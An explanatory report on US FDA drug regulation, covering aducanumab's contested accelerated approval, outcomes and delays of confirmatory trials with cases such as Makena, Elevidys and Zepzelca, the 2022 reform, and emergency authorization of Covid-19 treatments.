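In May 2019, two months after the trials stopped, Biogen's head of research told Billy Dunn, the FDA's senior neurology official, about the newer data at a conference in Philadelphia. At a formal meeting in June, the FDA and Biogen agreed to analyse the trials together. They then had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in one year, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report from the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce. At least 66 of the calls and emails had no official record.

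Frequent contact with Biogen does not show that the FDA reached the wrong answer. The agency's policy is to advise sponsors during development, and someone had to work out why two identical trials had produced conflicting results. At the June meeting, FDA officials listed five possible conclusions, including that the drug was ineffective and that Biogen needed to run another trial. An internal FDA review concluded in May 2021 that the collaboration had gone beyond the norm in some respects but was appropriate for such an important disease.

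The treatment of the FDA's statisticians is more troubling. The same committees' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022), a collection of FDA records, contains the internal review and the minutes of a later meeting at which both sides made their case. From about October 2019, the statisticians were no longer invited to the working group. The clinical reviewer said this was because they might be uncomfortable with exploratory analyses. A statistician had told colleagues that September that the evidence fell short, but in October the agency told Biogen that it pointed towards full approval.

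The clinical reviewers relied on EMERGE, supported by the phase I trial. They thought lower doses and a few patients who declined unusually fast could explain much of the failure of ENGAGE. The low-dose results were similar in both trials, which suggested to them that the trials did not really contradict each other.

The statisticians looked for other signs that a higher dose worked better, but several comparisons suggested the opposite. Among EMERGE patients who enrolled after the dose increase, those on the low dose did better than those on the high dose. People without the gene variant could receive the full dose from the start, yet they generally benefited less than carriers. In ENGAGE, removing three of the four fast decliners did not change the result, although the clinical reviewers had other analyses in which unusual patients affected the results more.

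They also disagreed about whether EMERGE's other measures counted. To limit chance findings, Biogen had set the order in which it would test its endpoints. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues say the high dose could continue to the next measure even if the low dose failed. On that reading, EMERGE succeeded on all four main measures. Emerson and the FDA's statisticians say the low dose had to succeed on the primary scale before any further tests, and it did not.

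The dispute most relevant to accelerated approval was over whether patients who lost more amyloid declined less. The statisticians found little or no correlation between the two in individual patients in EMERGE. The FDA's clinical pharmacologists replied that comparing individuals can mislead, because a link can be strong between groups even when it is hard to see in individuals. They compared groups on different doses and found that groups that lost more amyloid tended to decline less. The statisticians thought this pattern depended too heavily on the small phase I trial.

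### From regular to accelerated approval

Biogen applied for regular approval in July 2020. On 6 November the FDA put the evidence before a committee of outside advisers. Normally the agency and the company each write their own briefing document for such a meeting, but this time they wrote one together. The FDA had done this nine times before, always for cancer drugs. Its statisticians saw a draft only two or three days before their comments were due. FDA staff once asked Biogen to move an FDA-written paragraph into the company's section. The FDA's internal review concluded that a joint document was inappropriate when the agency's reviewers disagreed so much.

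Even so, the advisers' main vote was on whether EMERGE could reasonably serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, and *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021) reports that ten members voted no and one was uncertain. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reported that members objected to judging EMERGE separately from ENGAGE and were split on whether the drug's effects on amyloid and tau were associated with better cognition. Dunn had told them that the FDA was not using amyloid as a surrogate for effectiveness.

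In March and April 2021 the FDA took the question to an internal council of senior officials. Most members thought the evidence did not justify regular approval and recommended a third trial. One argued that wrongly approving the drug would be worse than wrongly rejecting it, since millions of people might take a useless drug that can make the brain swell. Another senior official suggested accelerated approval followed by a confirmatory trial. The council did not discuss the idea further because nobody had presented it as an option.

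After nine months of considering regular approval, the drug centre's leaders followed that suggestion and switched to accelerated approval within about three weeks of the council's last meeting, on 7 April. The head of biostatistics dissented, saying the evidence was too weak for any kind of approval. The heads of the FDA's cancer and biologics centres agreed with the switch. The agency told Biogen about the switch on 28 April and approved the drug on 7 June, without consulting its outside advisers again.

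Three of those advisers resigned within weeks. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". According to Alzforum, a news site for Alzheimer's researchers, seven committee members later complained in a medical journal that the FDA had never told them accelerated approval was possible. They argued that a good surrogate should correlate strongly with the clinical endpoint, and that the FDA's own statisticians had found no such correlation.

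### The FDA's defence

Patrizia Cavazzoni, who ran the FDA's drug centre, explained the decision on the day of approval in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease*. Her main argument was that the advisers had considered whether the trials proved that patients benefited, while the test for accelerated approval was whether aducanumab removed amyloid and whether that was reasonably likely to help them. Accelerated approval is meant for drugs with "residual uncertainty" about their benefit, she wrote, so that uncertainty was not in itself a reason to refuse approval.

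Aducanumab easily met the first half of that test. It had reduced amyloid in every study that measured it, with greater reductions at higher doses and over longer periods. Even the drug's harshest critics rarely disputed this.

For the second half, the FDA had evidence from more than aducanumab. Officials told Congress that they had relied on results from three antibodies, including lecanemab, from Biogen and the Japanese company Eisai, and donanemab, from Eli Lilly. In phase II trials of these two drugs, patients lost amyloid and declined more slowly. Lilly published its donanemab results in March 2021, four months after the advisers met. A commentary on Alzforum suggests that these results persuaded the FDA that amyloid was now a good enough surrogate.

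Patients also needed new treatments. More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's disease, and the FDA had approved no new kind of drug for it since 2003. Patients who wait several years for another trial lose abilities they will not recover. Cavazzoni and Dunn argued that early approvals of this kind had sped up progress against cancer, and that later studies had often confirmed the benefit. If aducanumab's confirmatory trial failed, the agency could remove the drug from sale.

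This argument is coherent, and it is right on its central legal point that the council's and advisers' doubts about clinical benefit did not settle whether amyloid was a reasonable surrogate. But donanemab does not explain the timing well. Lilly's results were already public when the council met, and pharmacologists showed the council data from other amyloid drugs, yet nobody presented accelerated approval as an option. According to the FDA's leaders, the change to accelerated approval came after the council had responded badly to regular approval.

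The FDA had also taken the opposite view of amyloid in its 2018 guidance on early Alzheimer's disease, writing that there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that effects on such markers were reasonably likely to predict benefit. That guidance was still in force when the agency approved aducanumab. New data can justify a change of mind, but the FDA did not ask outside experts whether these data were good enough.

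### The price and Medicare's response

Biogen priced aducanumab at $56,000 a year for a patient of average weight. Its consultants had advised that a price above $40,000 would maximize revenue, while $15,000 to $20,000 would bring the drug to the most patients. In September 2020 executives told the board that sales could peak at $18 billion a year. The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce also found that Biogen had planned to spend more than $3.3 billion on sales and marketing by 2024, over two and a half times the cost of developing the drug. The company expected most patients to be on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, and calculated that Medicare might pay $12 billion for the drug in one year.

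At the FDA's suggestion, the approval initially covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, though the trials had enrolled only people with early disease. Biogen's staff worried that they had no evidence for sicker patients and might lose credibility, but internal minutes recorded "NO plan to push back". A month after approval, following public criticism, Biogen asked the FDA to change the label to recommend starting treatment only in early disease.

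Hardly anyone bought the drug. Several large hospitals, insurers and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer or cover it. Biogen had hoped to earn more than a billion dollars from aducanumab in 2021 but earned $3 million, and then cut the price by about half. In April 2022 Medicare restricted coverage to patients in approved studies, in effect demanding the evidence that the FDA had agreed to wait for. The next month Biogen told investors it was dismantling most of the drug's sales operation.

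The FDA had given Biogen until August 2029 to complete the confirmatory trial, which was supposed to settle whether aducanumab works. In January 2024 the company announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial, so the trial will never produce results. Biogen said that it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's drugs and had no new concerns about aducanumab's safety or effectiveness.

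### Lecanemab and donanemab

The best later evidence about amyloid comes from trials of the other two antibodies. In September 2022 Biogen and Eisai announced that lecanemab had slowed decline in Clarity AD, a trial of 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease. Lilly reported a similar result in 2023 for donanemab in TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2, which enrolled 1,736. Both trials lasted about 18 months and used the same dementia scale as EMERGE, although the scale was not the main endpoint in the donanemab trial.

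| Drug and trial | Less decline than on placebo | Brain swelling, drug against placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, EMERGE | 0.39 points (22 percent) | 35 against 3 percent, both aducanumab trials combined |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE | None | As above |
| Lecanemab, Clarity AD | 0.45 points (27 percent) | 13 against 2 percent |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 0.70 points (29 percent) | 24 against 2 percent |

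The FDA gave regular approval to lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024. Both drugs clear amyloid, and each had slowed the disease in a large randomized trial. Neither trial had an identically designed counterpart that failed, as EMERGE did with ENGAGE. A third antibody, gantenerumab, failed in two trials in 2022, but it had removed less amyloid than its maker, Roche, expected. That fits the idea that a drug has to clear most of the amyloid to help, though people tend to find explanations like this after a trial fails, as they did for ENGAGE.

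A Cochrane review published in April 2026, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, was much less favourable. It pooled 17 trials with 20,342 participants. The reviewers judged the average effect on thinking and dementia severity after 18 months to be trivial, and the effect on daily functioning to be small at best. About 119 of every 1,000 people on anti-amyloid drugs had brain swelling, compared with 12 on placebo. The reviewers concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to bring meaningful improvement, and recommended that research move on to other treatments.

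Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the review. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reported that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn. Maria Carrillo of the Alzheimer's Association told HealthDay that the review had inappropriately included less relevant studies, and that patients in ordinary clinics were benefiting about as much as those in the phase III trials. Some of the older antibodies had barely reduced plaques, so we can't learn much about whether clearing plaques helps by averaging their results with those of lecanemab and donanemab. We would need to compare how much amyloid each drug removed with how much it slowed decline.

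Whether or not that objection is right, even donanemab's gain of 0.70 points is modest on an 18-point scale. The newer drugs also require regular infusions and repeated scans, and they carry a substantial risk of brain swelling. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether delaying decline by several months is worth these burdens and risks, and patients may reasonably decide differently.

### Amyloid and the evidence in June 2021

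The results for lecanemab and donanemab suggest that lowering amyloid predicts a small benefit when an antibody clears most of the plaque from people with early disease. They do not show that every drug that lowers amyloid will help, or that a given fall in amyloid brings a predictable amount of benefit. Aducanumab may have worked about as well as lecanemab, less well, or not at all.

When the FDA decided in June 2021 that lowering amyloid was "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit, it had promising phase II results for two other drugs and one successful phase III trial of aducanumab. It also had ENGAGE, in which aducanumab lowered amyloid but patients on the high dose did no better than those on placebo. Because ENGAGE measured both amyloid and clinical outcomes for the drug under review, it deserved more weight than the phase II trials. A reasonable official could have called amyloid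 a promising surrogate at that point, but "reasonably likely" was a stretch, particularly as the FDA's published position was still that the evidence was too weak.

The FDA could also have waited for a better test of amyloid. Clarity AD, a large trial that measured how patients fared, had been running since 2019 and reported 15 months after the approval. Given how few people took aducanumab in those 15 months, patients would have lost very little by waiting. The FDA could not have known that in advance, since it expected wide use, but wide use would also have exposed far more people to brain swelling from a drug that might not help them.

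## Confirmatory trials after approval, and withdrawal when they fail

Biogen never completed the confirmatory trial that the FDA required for aducanumab. Most sponsors do complete theirs, and their drugs usually convert to regular approval after about three years. But many trials finish late, and many conversions are based on a second surrogate endpoint. Patients can therefore take a drug for years, or indefinitely, without anyone showing that it helps them live longer or better.

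### How many approvals end in conversion

*30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, by the advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research, has the broadest count. It covers 344 approvals up to December 2024, counting each use of a drug separately because one drug can get accelerated approval for several diseases. Two narrower counts cover only cancer, which accounts for most accelerated approvals. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* follows drugs to August 2024. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) singles out approvals with more than five years of follow-up.

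| Approvals counted | Total | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided | Withdrawn, as a share of those decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All diseases, 1992–2024 | 344 | 189 (55%) | 45 (13%) | 110 (32%) | 19% |
| Cancer, 1992–2022 | 167 | 102 (61%) | 31 (19%) | 34 (20%) | 23% |
| Cancer, 2013–2017 | 46 | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) | 26% |

The last column matters because the overall withdrawal rate includes drugs whose trials are still running. Among approvals that have reached a decision, between a fifth and a quarter ended in withdrawal. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026), from the consultancy Precision AQ, calls withdrawals "uncommon", at 14 percent of all 291 approvals it counted.

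Most of the undecided drugs are recent, with 87 of the 110 in the broadest count approved within the previous five years. The 23 older ones are more worrying. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examines the 102 cancer conversions and finds that the most beneficial drugs tended to finish their trials soonest, while drugs that had shown little benefit or raised safety concerns at approval took longer. If the same holds for drugs still waiting, the final failure rate will be somewhat higher than the rate so far.

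The median time to conversion is 3.2 years for approvals up to 2021, according to Kaltenboeck and colleagues. It may be falling. Precision AQ gives a median of 45.9 months for drugs approved up to 2014 and 33.6 months for those approved since. Part of that drop arises because a recently approved drug, such as one approved in 2023, is counted only if it has already converted, which leaves out the slow ones. For drugs approved since 2021 and still waiting, the median projected time is 47.4 months, no shorter than the median for drugs approved up to 2014. Liu and colleagues found that conversion slowed among cancer drugs approved between 2013 and 2017, from 1.6 years to 3.6.

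### Confirming one surrogate with another

Conversion is supposed to mean that a trial has verified clinical benefit. Liu and colleagues looked for evidence of longer survival or better quality of life for their 46 older cancer approvals and found it for 20. Another 19 had shown neither, and seven had no results yet. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46, so it converted at least nine without either kind of evidence.

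They then looked at the evidence the FDA used for all 48 conversions among cancer drugs approved from 2013 to 2023. Overall survival supported 19 of them. Progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, supported 21. Tumour shrinkage supported seven, including five where the FDA also considered how long the shrinkage lasted. The FDA converted the remaining drug despite a negative trial. So 28 of the 48 conversions relied on a surrogate, often one only slightly closer to what patients care about than the original. In the kidney pill example, this would be like selling the pill on the basis of a six-month urine test and then confirming its benefit with a two-year urine test.

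*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci et al., 2025) found a similar gap in an overlapping group of 90 cancer approvals. The FDA had verified clinical benefit for 51, but only 27 had evidence of longer survival.

Progression-free survival has a reasonable defence. In many trials, patients in the control group switch to the new drug once their cancer grows, and few doctors would want to forbid this. But the switch hides some of the drug's effect on overall survival. Suppose a drug adds six months of life if patients take it first, and four months if they take it only after their cancer has grown. If everyone in the control group switches, the groups will differ by only two months, which may be too small a difference to detect.

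Although this explains why a survival benefit might be hard to see, it doesn't show that the benefit exists. Kaltenboeck and colleagues note that some cancer drugs improved progression-free survival but shortened lives, mostly where the early effect was small or the drug was toxic. In the American Association for Cancer Research article *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), Cliff sensibly suggests that trials should measure survival in cancers that kill quickly. In slower cancers, where later treatments blur the survival result, Cliff suggests that sponsors should at least collect good data on quality of life.

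The choice of endpoint is hard to revisit because the FDA has much less power over a sponsor after converting an accelerated approval to a regular one. It can no longer threaten to end the accelerated approval if further trials are late, and the drug is harder to remove from the market.

### Why the trials run late

The inspector general of the US health department reviewed all 278 accelerated approvals that the FDA's drug centre had granted by the end of 2021. The resulting 2022 report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, found that 104 had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original due date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Medicare and its low-income counterpart, Medicaid, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with overdue trials.

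A third of unfinished trials were late, but many of the others weren't due yet. Craven (2022) notes in *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway* that a quarter of the 278 approvals dated from 2020 and 2021. A fairer test counts only trials that had finished or should have. Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome did this for drugs approved from 2012 to 2021, in a study that HCPLive covered, and found that 54 of 100 trials were late. RAPS reported that the figure was 93 percent for trials outside cancer.

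One cause is that patients have little reason to join. Before approval, a trial may be the only way to get a new drug. Afterwards, a doctor can prescribe it, while a patient who joins the trial has extra blood tests and scans and may get the placebo. Suppose the kidney pill's trial needs 1,200 patients and recruits 200 a month, so it fills in six months. If the pill goes on sale before recruitment starts and only 50 patients a month are still willing to join, filling the trial takes two years, and the result arrives eighteen months late. If 900 patients have already joined when the pill goes on sale, the delay is only four and a half months. Patients already in the trial may also leave if they suspect they are on placebo.

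The sponsor has little reason to hurry either. Parikh and colleagues tracked prescriptions for cancer drugs across 29 uses. Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty* reports that the drugs' share of prescriptions rose by an average of 23 percentage points after accelerated approval but by only one point after conversion to regular approval. A sponsor therefore gets nearly all of its extra sales before it confirms the drug's benefit. Completing the trial adds little to those sales and can end them if the trial fails.

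Companies don't always delay confirmatory trials deliberately. Many of these drugs come from small companies that haven't raised the money for a large trial and are waiting for a bigger partner. *FDA accelerates drug approvals, but then some follow-up trials lag*, in Medical Economics, adds two other common problems. Standard treatment may improve during the trial, leaving the control group on an outdated treatment, or another company may acquire the drug.

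Some sponsors avoid the recruitment problem by running the trial in different patients, usually people at an earlier stage of the same cancer who can't yet get the drug. This is one reason 30 of the 48 conversions that Liu and colleagues studied were for a different use from the original approval. The trial enrolls patients faster, but it may never show whether the drug helps the sicker patients who were first to take it, and if it fails, nobody knows what the failure means for them.

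Starting the confirmatory trial before approval seems to speed up both conversion to regular approval and withdrawal. FDA figures in The Cancer Letter (2022) show that cancer drugs converted after a median of 3.0 years if the trial was already running at approval, and after 5.0 years if it was not. For drugs that failed, withdrawal took 3.8 and 7.3 years respectively. Part of the gap may reflect differences between companies, since a sponsor with money and a promising drug is more likely to start its trial early. But timing probably explains a good deal of it, because the gap is large and a trial can't produce results before it begins.

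### Makena

When a confirmatory trial fails, the FDA usually asks the sponsor to withdraw the drug, and the sponsor agrees. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three sponsors that contested a proposed withdrawal. The longest dispute was over Makena, a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby.

The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 because fewer women on it gave birth before 37 weeks. Premature birth is dangerous for babies, so the agency expected the babies to be healthier too. The confirmatory trial, PROLONG, took until 2019. American doctors were already prescribing the drug, and most of the roughly 1,700 women in the trial were in Russia and Ukraine, with fewer than a quarter from the United States. The babies of women on Makena were no healthier than those of women on placebo, and 11.0 percent of women on the drug gave birth before 35 weeks, against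 11.5 percent on placebo, a difference that chance easily explains.

Makena's manufacturer argued that the women in PROLONG had a lower risk of premature birth than the Americans in the first trial, and that the drug might still help women at high risk. The argument had some basis, since more than half of the placebo group in the first trial had given birth early, far more than in PROLONG. But the manufacturer had to verify the benefit, and early approval had helped to create the weakness in PROLONG that it was citing. If selling a drug makes it hard to test at home, and the manufacturer can then dismiss a trial done abroad, no realistic trial can count against the drug.

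The FDA's outside advisers voted 9 to 7 in October 2019 to withdraw Makena. The agency proposed withdrawal a year later, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing, which took place in October 2022. The advisers at that hearing voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on sale, and the FDA removed it in April 2023. Makena had been on the market for twelve years, the last four after its confirmatory trial failed. The formal dispute, from the FDA's proposal to the drug's removal, took 30 months. An earlier dispute, over Avastin as a treatment for breast cancer, took 11 months.

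### Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys boys' muscles and usually kills them as young adults. Boys with the disease can't make enough dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle. Elevidys gives their cells a gene for a shortened version of the protein. The treatment costs $3.2 million and is given as a single infusion, so patients can't stop taking it if problems appear later, and withdrawing it from the market protects only people who have not yet had it.

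The FDA gave Elevidys accelerated approval in June 2023 for young children who could still walk. The confirmatory trial, EMBARK, missed its main endpoint. On a 34-point scale of movement, treated boys improved by 2.6 points and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Results on some other measures looked better, such as how quickly the boys could get up from the floor. Sarepta, the manufacturer, had not designed the trial to support conclusions from those measures, but families said such gains mattered to them. In June 2024 the FDA converted the approval to traditional approval for patients who could walk. It also gave accelerated approval for patients who could not walk, whom EMBARK had not enrolled.

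In 2025 patients began to die of acute liver failure after treatment, among them two teenagers who could no longer walk. That July the FDA, under new leadership, demanded that Sarepta stop all shipments. Kaltenboeck and colleagues call this unusual, because the agency did not use its own procedure for withdrawing a drug. Sarepta refused to stop supplying patients who could walk, but agreed within days. Parents campaigned for the treatment's return, and about a week after the pause began the FDA let shipments resume for patients who could walk. In November 2025 it removed patients who can't walk from the label and added its strongest warning about liver failure. The accelerated approval for them had lasted about seventeen months. The regular approval for patients who can walk remains in force.

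A formal withdrawal would have been slower, which is hard to defend while patients are dying, but it would have let families and doctors make their case before the decision rather than after it. The FDA's most serious problem came from 2024, when it widened the approval based on a failed trial. By the time of the deaths, doctors had treated nearly 1,000 patients, and the agency knew more about the drug's harms than about its benefits. Harms like liver failure can be seen in individual patients, but detecting a small improvement in movement requires comparing groups.

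### Zepzelca

Most withdrawals happen more quietly. In June 2020 the FDA gave Zepzelca accelerated approval for small cell lung cancer that had grown during or after chemotherapy, based on how often tumours shrank and how long the response lasted. The confirmatory trial, LAGOON, randomly assigned 724 patients with this type of cancer to Zepzelca alone, a lower dose of Zepzelca with another drug, or standard chemotherapy. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) gives the results.

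| | Median survival | Severe side effects from treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Zepzelca alone | 8.7 months | 35% |
| Zepzelca with irinotecan | 10.9 months | 62.6% |
| Standard chemotherapy | 10.7 months | 64.4% |

Neither Zepzelca group lived longer than the patients on chemotherapy. Median survival was two months shorter for those who took Zepzelca alone, as American patients had for six years, though they had far fewer severe side effects. The manufacturer, Jazz Pharmaceuticals, has released only summary figures, so it isn't clear how much of the two-month difference is due to chance. Either way, tumour shrinkage had been a poor guide to survival.

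Jazz announced the results on 12 June 2026 and said in August that it would ask the FDA to remove the use from Zepzelca's label. The approval for that use ended on 30 September. Jazz had less to lose than Makena's manufacturer because it can still sell Zepzelca as a maintenance treatment, which the FDA approved separately in October 2025.

Zepzelca was removed six years and three months after approval, but less than four months after the trial result. The dispute over Makena drew more attention, but a faster withdrawal procedure would have changed almost nothing for a drug like Zepzelca, because most of the delay came from waiting for the trial.

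### The 2022 reform

Congress changed the rules through the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act in December 2022, after the controversy over aducanumab. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it grants accelerated approval. By the day of approval, it must set the trial's conditions, which can include enrolment targets and a completion date. Sponsors must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year. If a trial fails, or a sponsor doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA can use a faster withdrawal procedure. The sponsor still gets an explanation, a meeting and a written appeal, and the public can comment, but the agency no longer has to hold the kind of hearing that Makena's manufacturer waited two years for.

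The most important of these powers is optional. The act lets the agency insist that a trial be under way but does not require every sponsor to have one, as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *New Draft Guidance From FDA* (2025). An expert interviewed for NPR's *The FDA recently gained more leverage over pharmaceutical companies* (2023) described the new powers as generally "discretionary rather than mandatory".

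The agency has said how it means to use that discretion in FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), which is still a draft. It generally intends to refuse accelerated approval until the trial is underway, and it will consider three things:

- The trial has a target completion date that fits diligent work, given the disease and the design.
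- The sponsor's progress and plans give enough assurance that the trial will finish on time.
- Patients have started to enrol in the part of the trial that will test the benefit.

The third condition is easy to meet, since the draft sets no minimum number of patients. Reviewers can be strict about the second. Before applying, a sponsor should propose benchmarks, such as the number of patients enrolled and hospitals taking part by the approval date. If the sponsor misses them, the FDA will weigh its reasons and its plan for catching up. The agency may require full enrollment before approval if recruitment is likely to collapse once the drug is on sale.

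A sponsor can also satisfy the test with a single trial. The maker of the kidney pill could enrol all 1,200 patients, apply for accelerated approval on their six-month urine tests, and keep following the same patients until it can compare kidney failures between the two groups. The patients were randomly assigned before the pill went on sale, so the sponsor doesn't have to recruit for a second trial. It still has to persuade people in the placebo group to stay once the pill is on sale.

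The draft allows exceptions. A trial of a drug for an infectious disease may have to wait for an outbreak, and some sponsors of drugs for very rare diseases can't reasonably start a confirmatory trial before approval. Forzinity, which the FDA approved in September 2025, treats Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 known living patients in the United States. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, its small manufacturer had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that came with the approval. A strict rule would have required the company to start the trial before it had the money. The FDA instead let it start enrolling patients in early 2026.

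The FDA has enforced the requirement in other cases. In 2024 it turned down a drug because its trial was still at the dose-finding stage and had not begun enrolling patients for the stage that would test the benefit (Premier Research, *Accelerated Approval and Confirmatory Trials*). Patients already had other drugs for the same disease, so the delay harmed them less than it might have.

### Results by late 2026

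It is too early to tell whether the benefits of drugs approved under the new rules will be confirmed sooner. The first of these drugs reached the market in 2023. The median time to conversion to full approval is about three years, so many of their trials would still be running in late 2026 even under the old rules. The evidence so far is about overdue trials and withdrawals.

The backlog of overdue confirmatory trials seems to have improved since 2022, though the available figures are not directly comparable. Dardouri and DiStefano (2026), in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*, found 24 overdue trial requirements in January 2026, with a median delay of 4.6 months. Seven were more than a year late. In 2022, 35 approvals had overdue trials, which were about 20 months late on average. The 2026 figures cover individual requirements while the 2022 figures cover approvals, and a few very late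 trials raise an average much more than a median. The remaining delays still matter, and one of them concerns a lung cancer drug that more than 33,000 Americans could be eligible to take.

Withdrawals have also sped up, but the change began before the law. Of the 35 approvals withdrawn by the time of the inspector general's 2022 review, 18 had been withdrawn since January 2021. That year, the FDA's cancer office began reviewing old approvals whose trials had failed and pressing sponsors to give them up. The clearest test of the new procedure is Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug whose manufacturer fought withdrawal. It was off the market seven months after the FDA proposed withdrawal, compared with 30 months for Makena. But this is only one case, and Avastin's withdrawal took just four months longer under the old rules.

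The requirement for a running trial would probably help more outside cancer than within it. According to FDA figures, 75 percent of the cancer drugs that later confirmed a benefit already had a trial running at approval. If starting early really saves two years, the rule would save two years for the remaining quarter, or about six months on average across the whole group. Sponsors of other drugs have been late much more often, so they have more room to improve, but they are also the most likely to qualify for exceptions.

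Parikh and a colleague found that sponsors were more likely to finish confirmatory trials on time when the FDA had let them use less rigorous endpoints. An agency under pressure to reduce delays could allow such endpoints more often, which would shrink the backlog without teaching patients any more about their drugs.

The new powers also do not help if the FDA chooses not to use them. Ocaliva, a liver drug it approved in 2016, failed its confirmatory trial. In 2024 the agency refused to convert its accelerated approval to regular approval, but left the drug on sale while it considered more data. It asked the manufacturer to withdraw the drug only in 2025, after finding further safety problems. The FDA also approved Sarepta's first Duchenne drug, Exondys 51, in 2016. Key FDA staff had thought patients would need about 10 percent of the normal level of dystrophin to benefit, and the drug produced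 less than 1 percent. Sarepta missed the deadline for its confirmatory results and was still selling the drug in April 2026. Two of its related drugs failed their own trial in November 2025, and the company said it would apply to convert them to regular approval anyway.

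## Emergency authorization of Covid-19 treatments

Emergency use authorization (EUA) requires less evidence than accelerated approval. In 2020 the FDA used it to authorize two treatments for hospitalized Covid-19 patients: the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine and blood plasma from people who had recovered. A large British trial called RECOVERY found that neither treatment saved lives, but that a cheap steroid did.

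### The legal test

The US health secretary has to declare that circumstances justify emergency use before the FDA can authorize a product for it. Under the U.S. Code, the grounds can be a domestic, military or public health emergency, or a threat to national security, involving a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. On 4 February 2020, the secretary found that Covid was a public health emergency, and on 27 March issued the declaration for drugs. The FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine the next day.

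For each product, the FDA must reach four conclusions:

- The agent behind the emergency can cause a serious or life-threatening disease.
- It is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against it.
- The product's known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.
- No adequate, approved and available alternative exists.

Officials can reach the second conclusion on very little evidence. They must consider all the scientific evidence, but they need data from controlled trials only "if available". The FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017), its guidance on the law, counts laboratory and animal results as evidence. The fourth condition is also flexible. An approved drug is not "available" if supplies are too short, and it may not be "adequate" if some patients are allergic to it.

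There is a good argument for a low standard. Suppose that 250 of every 1,000 patients in hospital with a new disease die. A drug has a one in ten chance of cutting deaths by a fifth, and its side effects will kill two patients in 1,000 whether it works or not. Giving it to 1,000 patients would save five lives on average and kill two. The drug probably doesn't work, but its potential benefits outweigh its risks. Neither this calculation nor the legal test accounts for whether anyone will ever find out if the drug works.

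The FDA must try to ensure that patients know what is uncertain about the product and that they can refuse it. The statute allows but does not oblige the agency to require doctors or manufacturers to collect data on whether the product works. The authorization lasts until the declaration ends or the FDA revokes it. The agency must review it periodically and can revise or revoke it to protect public health or if the product no longer meets the criteria. These decisions are "committed to agency discretion", which generally keeps courts from reviewing them.

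| | Emergency authorization | Accelerated approval | Regular approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available for | Products for a declared emergency | Serious conditions, if the drug improves on existing treatments | Any condition |
| Evidence of benefit | Reasonable to believe the product may be effective | Substantial evidence of an effect on an endpoint reasonably likely to predict benefit | Substantial evidence of clinical benefit, or of an effect on a validated surrogate |
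| Controlled trials before release | Considered if available | Required | Required |
| Trials after release | Optional | Confirmatory trial required | Required only in some cases |
| How it ends | The FDA revokes it or the declaration ends | Conversion, or withdrawal by a formal procedure | Withdrawal by a formal procedure |

### Hydroxychloroquine

Doctors use hydroxychloroquine for malaria, lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. A federal agency, rather than a company, asked the FDA to authorize it and the closely related drug chloroquine for Covid, so that hospitals could draw on the national stockpile. President Trump promoted the drugs at a press briefing nine days before the authorization, according to BioCentury's *Asserting its independence, FDA revokes chloroquine authorizations*.

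In its letter of 28 March, the FDA (2020) described the evidence as "limited in-vitro and anecdotal clinical data". The drugs had stopped the virus in laboratory dishes. According to a brief report on 100 patients in China, the virus cleared faster than in an unspecified control group. In a French survey of 20 patients, the amount of virus fell over six days, but the comparison group was not randomized. The FDA thought, based on other viral infections, that less virus might mean better outcomes, so it was relying on the amount of virus as a surrogate, with only weak evidence that the drugs reduced it. A randomized trial of 30 patients, described in *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics*, found no such effect. After a week, the virus had cleared in 13 of 15 patients on hydroxychloroquine and 14 of 15 without it.

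The agency had practical reasons too. It knew the drug's side effects from decades of other uses. Doctors were already giving it to so many Covid patients that researchers running trials and people who took it for other diseases were having trouble getting it. The authorization covered only hospital patients who could not join a trial.

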